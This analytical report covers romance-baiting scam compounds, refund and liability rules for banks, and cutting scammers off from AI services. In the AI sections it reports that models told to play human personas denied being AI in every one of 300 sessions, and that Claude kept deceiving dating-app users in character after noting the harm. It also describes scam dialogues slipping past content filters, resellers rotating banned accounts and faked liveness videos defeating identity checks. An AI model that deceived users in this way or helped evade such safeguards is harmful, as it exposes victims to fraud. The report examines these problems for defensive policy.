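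The police also revise their half-year figures upwards, so the latest fall may turn out to be smaller than it looks. They first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456 million (The Star, *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025*, 2025) and later at S$500 million. If the 2026 figure rises by the same proportion, it will reach about S$450 million, a fall of 10 percent. The 2024 figure rose by 35 percent after it was first published, and a revision that large would turn the latest fall into an increase.

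Warning victims probably prevented more losses than restricting their accounts. In the first half of 2026, police and banks texted more than 9,180 people who seemed to be in the middle of a scam. The police estimate that this prevented S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 a person, but the estimate depends on how much each person would otherwise have sent. A separate operation with Coinbase and six other exchanges prevented over S$2.9 million in losses in June, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Third joint operation by police and cryptocurrency exchanges* (2026). Banks have also been blocking or holding payments that would drain large accounts since October 2025. By June 2026, the authorities had restricted 1,423 money mules' access to services such as banking.

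Singapore's control over text senders worked well, but only for texts. Government agencies send nearly all their texts under one protected name, gov.sg, and the police know of no scam text that has used it. Yet cases in which scammers impersonated officials rose 123.6 percent in 2025. The scammers mostly used phone calls and WhatsApp. These impersonation cases fell 23 percent in the first half of 2026. Scams that began with a phone call halved in the same period, so call blocking may have helped.

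The way victims paid also shifted. Cryptocurrency losses fell 43 percent in the first half of 2026, accounting for more than half of the total fall, while other losses fell only 10 percent. The police think a new tracing team and public warnings may have reduced cryptocurrency losses, but their figure for those losses excludes bank transfers to fake cryptocurrency platforms. Losses to investment scams of all kinds fell just 5 percent, so some scammers may have gone back to asking for ordinary transfers. Others now send couriers to collect cash, gold and luxury watches. The police have started training gold dealers' staff to spot victims, but give no total for what the couriers took.

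### Did other countries' victims lose more?

National figures can't show whether scammers who gave up on Australians switched to victims in another country, such as Japan, and regional totals are too large for such a shift to be noticeable. Australian losses fell by about A$0.5 billion between 2023 and 2025, while the UN's estimate for the wider region rose by at least US$50 billion. Even if scammers had made up the entire Australian decline elsewhere, that money would account for less than 1 percent of the regional increase.

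China, South Korea and Taiwan report the largest losses in the region, according to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026). China is on that list despite its efforts to protect its own citizens, so strong controls at home don't drive all the scammers away. Chat records from seized compounds would be better evidence of how scammers respond to controls. If the share of Australians among the people workers contacted fell after a new control while the total number contacted stayed the same, the control had probably moved the fraud to other countries.

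### Cloned voices and willing customers

Banks have to check that a customer is who she claims to be and that nobody is deceiving her. AI could undermine both checks, but the evidence so far suggests that the second is more vulnerable.

British losses to telephone banking fraud fell 53 percent in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. They fell even though many banks recognise customers by their voice, which ought to make telephone banking vulnerable to cloned voices. UK Finance attributes part of the fall to voice recognition, though fewer people now bank by phone.

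Fake faces and documents may be a bigger problem. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in UK Finance's report that criminals use deepfakes to open accounts and "selfie injections" to bypass identity checks, but they don't say how often. Cases in which criminals used stolen or fake documents to open a card account in someone else's name fell 13 percent in 2025, to 21,141, so those figures don't show a surge in successful deepfakes. A surge might be harder to detect in accounts opened under invented names, because there is no real person to complain.

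Identity checks don't stop romance-baiting payments, because the real account holder is making them. In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8 percent of scams in the first half of 2026. Warnings and name checks work best when the customer is about to pay someone other than the person she intends to pay, such as a criminal posing as her solicitor. That kind of fraud has fallen from over half of British authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 to under a quarter, while investment and romance scams reached record levels. UK Finance explains that people who trust the payee tend to go ahead despite warnings. Romance scams also involve nearly ten payments on average, and the early ones are often too small to look unusual.

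Scammers can prepare a victim for the bank's questions, and AI probably makes this easier. Compound workers already paste conversations into chatbots to get a reply, so they could paste in a bank's warning and ask how to explain it away. None of the three countries publishes figures on how often that happens. In City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, UK Finance's Ruth Ray says AI makes it easier for criminals to run sophisticated scams. That is plausible, but the loss figures don't separate AI's effect from other causes.

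Some defences work even when the customer can't spot a fake. Singapore's main banks now send a notification through their apps when they ring a customer, and a scammer can't produce one even with a perfect copy of a bank employee's voice. The notifications don't help a customer who wants to send money to a scammer she met online and believes is a friend.

Australian companies are also using AI to waste scammers' time. TPG Telecom has diverted scam callers to chatbots that pose as victims, which have kept the callers talking for a total of seven months. If that means continuous conversation, it is about as many hours as one scam compound worker works in a year of 14-hour shifts. Commonwealth Bank runs thousands of similar bots, whose main value is probably the account details and scripts they collect.

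### Who should bear the loss

Early Warning Services, which operates the American payment network Zelle, thinks the focus on payments is misplaced. Zelle's *Facts About Foreign Scam Centers* (2026) compares a crackdown on payments alone to fighting drug trafficking "by regulating handoffs" while the factories keep producing, and calls for pressure on the governments that tolerate scam compounds. Early Warning Services is owned by a group of large American banks, which would probably have to pay many of the refunds if the United States copied the British rule.

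Operators have survived a lot of pressure on compounds by moving, but a victim's bank can still stop a transfer wherever they go. Zelle is right that blocking payments doesn't free captive workers or close compounds, but governments can keep putting pressure on compounds as well.

Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, takes a different view from Zelle. In *PSR's evaluation of APP fraud reimbursement* (2026), Pay.UK's strategy chief, David Crawford, welcomes signs that the British reimbursement rule encouraged firms to invest in prevention. Pay.UK can accept the rule more easily because banks and payment firms pay the refunds.

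British banks make an argument about technology companies much like Zelle's. Responding to the evaluation, UK Finance said that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud" and that the companies whose services scammers use should take more responsibility. It points out that 66 percent of APP cases begin online, but many of those are small purchase scams, and the online cases account for only 32 percent of the money lost. Another 24 percent of losses have no known origin, so the online share could be from a third to just over half. Even a third is enough to justify asking the platforms to contribute.

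The British results support the view that companies do more when they bear the loss. Firms that received stolen money had been able to close mule accounts for years, and those with the worst records improved sharply once they owed half the refund. Britain is still the only country with such a rule, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist. In Australia, about a third of the victims who reported a loss to one legal advice service in late 2025 said banks or lenders were holding them liable for scam-related debts. Singapore has proposed fines of up to S$10 million for online platforms that break its anti-scam codes.

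Britain's refund rules exclude cryptocurrency exchanges, which leaves a large gap in banks' incentives. A bank usually owes nothing when a customer sends her savings to an exchange and then on to a scammer, the normal route in romance-baiting. Extending the rules would give banks a reason to hold those payments, but they would be paying for a theft that happens one step later, at a company they don't control. Splitting the refund with the exchange would be fairer, as long as the exchange is somewhere a British regulator can make it pay. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) sets December 2026 as the date for a formal consultation on changes to the rules.

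## Cutting scammers off from AI models and tools

Scammers who use a chatbot to explain away a bank's warning usually get the chatbot from a company that can close their accounts. Access to AI looks promising on the first two tests of a chokepoint, because compound workers routinely use ChatGPT and only a few companies make the strongest models. It is less clear that an AI company can recognise a scammer, or that a crew would have much trouble replacing a closed account.

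### The accounts OpenAI and Anthropic closed

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes an early group of banned users, apparently in Cambodia, who mostly used ChatGPT to translate private chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. They also wrote comments under social media posts by men who seemed to be over 40, often about golf. Many attempts failed, and some targets told the scammers to leave them alone.

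Later bans caught more of the scammers' office work. A centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory beds, and some of its operators asked about criminal penalties for online scams, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around Poipet, Cambodia, that kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines.

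A third operation, also probably in Cambodia, had automated part of the conversation. It bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT and some automated replies pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". Staff also had ChatGPT write daily reports giving each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) estimates that the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the evidence is mainly what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify.

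Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found automation on a much larger scale at a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio used more than 4,700 Claude personas to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, an average of up to 94 each. The studio also paid real people to handle video calls and follow users on social media.

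This goes well beyond the small trials that compound insiders described in 2024 and 2025. But the studio made its money by charging users for messages, so the case doesn't show that AI can persuade someone to hand over their pension.

When the companies explain how they found such accounts, they often credit a lead from outside. WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI about the Poipet network. An independent researcher led Anthropic to a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users, which offered romance scammers several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ" one (Anthropic, 2025). The companies may be keeping quiet about their own detection methods, but these cases suggest that their monitoring misses a good deal.

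Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation and, like Meta's counts of removed accounts, does not show how many users came back.

OpenAI reports that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, changing some of their behaviour to avoid detection. There is no good public measurement of how long restarting takes, and the closest evidence concerns other kinds of misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Alibaba has far more money than a scam crew, but a crew can get access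 through resellers that maintain such pools for their customers, as the dating-app studio did.

### Why filters miss a friendly message

Gressel and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first was that models are expected to admit to being an AI when asked. They told three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to play a human persona, then asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?" They repeated each question 20 times per model, in separate sessions. In all 300 sessions, the model kept pretending to be human.

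The second test covered content filters, which developers can use to check messages for harmful material. Sending real victims' chats to outside companies would have been unethical, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues based on a scammer playbook. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before anyone asked for money. Three experts reviewed 40 percent of them for realism. For comparison, the researchers generated 250 dialogues each of tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chat. They counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged at least one message in it.

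| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues, but the researchers read the flagged messages and judged every one a false alarm. For example, the filter classed a scammer's message to a victim, "I'm rooting for your awkwardness", as harassment. The other two filters' flags were also mistaken, so the researchers put the true detection rate at zero.

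That may be slightly harsh, since a moderator who opened one of those 47 conversations for the wrong reason might still have noticed the scam. But a week of flirting between two honest people might set off the filter just as often. The 0.4 percent doesn't rule this out, because the researchers don't report how long or how flirtatious their ordinary chats were.

The Llama Guard result is the most informative, because the other two filters screen mainly for abusive language and missed every tax scam as well. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. There was almost nothing for it to detect in the romance-baiting messages, because asking about someone's day is harmless in itself. The request for money comes later, usually from a senior specialist who may not use AI to make it.

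The test shows that checking messages one at a time doesn't work. It didn't cover the account-level investigations that led to the bans, so AI companies may still be able to find scammers that way. An investigator looking at a whole account may see a spreadsheet of workers' fines, or one user writing as several different women.

Even a scammer's whole account can look legitimate. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception and the charges "were not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness, but still answered in character.

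A messaging company or bank may have better reason to intervene in a scam than the AI company whose chatbot translated the messages. Suppose a scam worker asks a chatbot to translate "My uncle taught me to trade gold, and I made $4,000 today." The AI company can't tell whether this is true. The messaging company may know that the sender opened the account on Monday and has since written to 300 strangers, some of whom complained. The recipient's bank may see a 63-year-old customer moving her savings to a cryptocurrency exchange for the first time. In the February 2025 case, OpenAI could not tell whether the payments the scammers discussed had taken place.

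### What a banned crew can use instead

A scammer who loses an account can most easily replace it by buying access to another account with the same company from a reseller. Resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, and pass their clients' requests through these accounts. If Anthropic closes one account, the reseller can switch to another, and the scammer may not notice.

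A crew can also change providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several models. The dating-app studio already used Claude for conversation, a small model from another company to suggest replies to its paid workers, and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies, which matters because a ban by one provider alone would have left the studio with two working models.

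Developers can't cut scammers off from open-weight models by closing their accounts, because anyone can download the models' files and run them without the developer's continuing permission. Anthropic encountered this limit with a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so closing his account stopped him from getting more help with the software but did not shut the system down.

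Scam syndicates already employ AI specialists who could set up such a model, though they would need suitable computers and someone to maintain them. Managers who fear surveillance through Chinese models have less reason to worry when the model runs on the crew's own machines and sends nothing to its developer. Quality is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The AI that won volunteers' trust in the week-long experiment used models available in early 2025, and translating small talk is easier than winning trust. Nobody seems to have measured how many compounds have switched.

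### Face-swap sellers

Haotian AI, a Chinese program, replaces a caller's face during live video calls on WhatsApp, Zoom or Microsoft Teams. In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter describes a video call with someone who appeared to have the reporter's own face, including the stubble and the bags under the eyes. The fake face still looked real when the caller pinched his cheek and covered his nose.

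The software has earned its makers more than $4 million, according to beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, an extract from the same investigation. They probably built it on open-source tools, so a competitor could build something similar. UN officials had already identified more than ten face-swapping tools that criminals in Southeast Asia might be using, according to *The ultra realistic AI face swapping platform driving romance scams* (2025).

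Haotian's main advantage is its technical support, which lets people with little skill use the software. Customers have to be able to find the company to get that support, so the company is easier to disrupt than its code. Haotian has promoted the software through a public Telegram channel with more than 20,000 subscribers. Removing that channel would cut customers off from help and updates, which they would need when a new version of WhatsApp or Zoom broke the software.

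So far, governments seem to have acted against face-swap sellers mainly by closing the escrow markets where they advertise. One seller, Haotian, was still operating in 2026, after the Huione and Tudou markets had both closed. Even if a campaign against these sellers succeeded, scammers could have a real person take the call, as some compounds and the dating-app studio already do.

### What a ban can still achieve

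Access to AI therefore fails the third test of a chokepoint for the tasks most scam workers use it for, because a worker who loses a free ChatGPT account can open another or use a different translator.

Bans probably do more damage to automated operations. The dating apps' 2.36 million messages in two weeks average about two per second. An operation of that size needs a large, steady supply of AI, which makes it more conspicuous than a worker using AI in a browser, and losing its accounts can interrupt thousands of conversations at once. Cost also matters more to these operations. Compounds have so far found trafficked workers cheaper than AI, so making AI more expensive or less reliable should delay full automation, though it also keeps forced labour competitive.

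Denying scammers the best models might also lower the quality of their work. Anthropic reports that researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's strongest public model and switched to models with weaker safeguards. Losing access to the best models hurts someone who needs expert hacking, but matters little to a scammer who needs a friendly message in Spanish. The scam cases that Anthropic described didn't involve its most capable models.

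OpenAI also judged that how a scam reaches people significantly affects its success, however much AI it uses. The Indonesian operation depended heavily on paid adverts, so closing its advertising accounts might well have hurt it more than cutting off its access to ChatGPT.

These investigations may be most valuable for the information they produce. The Indonesian operation's daily reports listed victims, the staff assigned to them and how much the crew still hoped to take. Police who received such a list quickly enough could warn the victims, as the FBI does in Operation Level Up. OpenAI says it shares information with the authorities but doesn't report whether anyone contacted the victims. An immediate ban can also limit what investigators learn, because they can no longer watch the operation. By waiting a few days, the company could identify more victims, but it would knowingly be helping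 the scammers in the meantime.

### Identity checks, shared warnings and liability

AI companies could ask customers to prove who they are, as banks do. Anthropic already requires this of some accounts that show signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans those that fail the check.

Criminals can get around such checks. In 2026 police in Jiaozhou, in eastern China, broke up a group that bought people's names, identity numbers and photographs for less than $2 a set. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026), the group used AI to make the photographs blink and turn their heads, fed the videos into apps' identity checks, and sold more than 80,000 accounts. Compounds buy identities for $70 to $100. If those identities also passed an AI company's checks, replacing one every month would cost at most about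 1 percent of the $10,500 that a scammer bringing in $350 a day makes in 30 days.

Checking everyone's identity would also put off people who use AI to protect themselves. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. Someone with a suspicious text may not want to upload a passport before asking about it. Dissidents have an even stronger reason to stay anonymous. Checking business customers that buy AI in bulk would affect far fewer people and cover the operations most capable of automating fraud. Resellers would still try to pass as legitimate businesses, though.

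Stricter filters could also block people trying to avoid scams, because a scammer and a worried victim may paste in exactly the same message. If a filter blocked both, the same estimate implies that up to three-quarters of the requests it stopped would come from people checking whether they were being cheated.

Gressel and colleagues propose looking for patterns over a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to money. This addresses the weakness they found in the filters, but AI companies would have to store and analyse weeks of intimate chat, most of it between people who have done nothing wrong. AI companies also agree to keep no data from some business customers. This protects hospitals and law firms, but the platform that served the banned scientists also used such a service to hide its content.

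The researchers also want models to disclose that they are AI when asked. That would help against a fully automated persona, but not much when a trafficked worker copies the replies by hand, because he can leave out the disclosure.

Sharing warnings between companies looks more useful, since each sees a different part of the fraud. WhatsApp's tip to OpenAI led to the Poipet bans, and Anthropic told Apple and Google how the dating apps had hidden their payment pages from app-store reviewers. If a scammer asks a chatbot to translate payment instructions, the account number or wallet address in them could help a bank or exchange stop the next transfer. Sharing only such details would expose much less of victims' private lives than sharing chats. But mistakes would also spread further. A translator who works for a fraud victim's lawyer could lose access to several AI services and a bank account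 because one company misread her work.

Legislators could also make AI companies pay part of victims' losses, which might change their behaviour as Britain's reimbursement rule seems to have changed the banks'. But an AI company's share would be harder to set than a bank's. A bank that receives stolen money has handled it directly, and investigators can see exactly how much passed through. A chatbot may have translated 40 of the 900 messages a victim received, and another translator could have done the same job. A company that owed money in such cases might refuse to translate any romantic messages.

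A narrower rule would make an AI company liable only if it kept serving an account after a credible warning from the police or another company. The company would not have to spot fraud from conversations alone, which is hard, but the rule would also encourage companies to close accounts whenever someone complained, and people abuse complaint systems. For example, Anthropic found an Iranian surveillance unit using Claude to build tools that included a bot for reporting Telegram accounts en masse.
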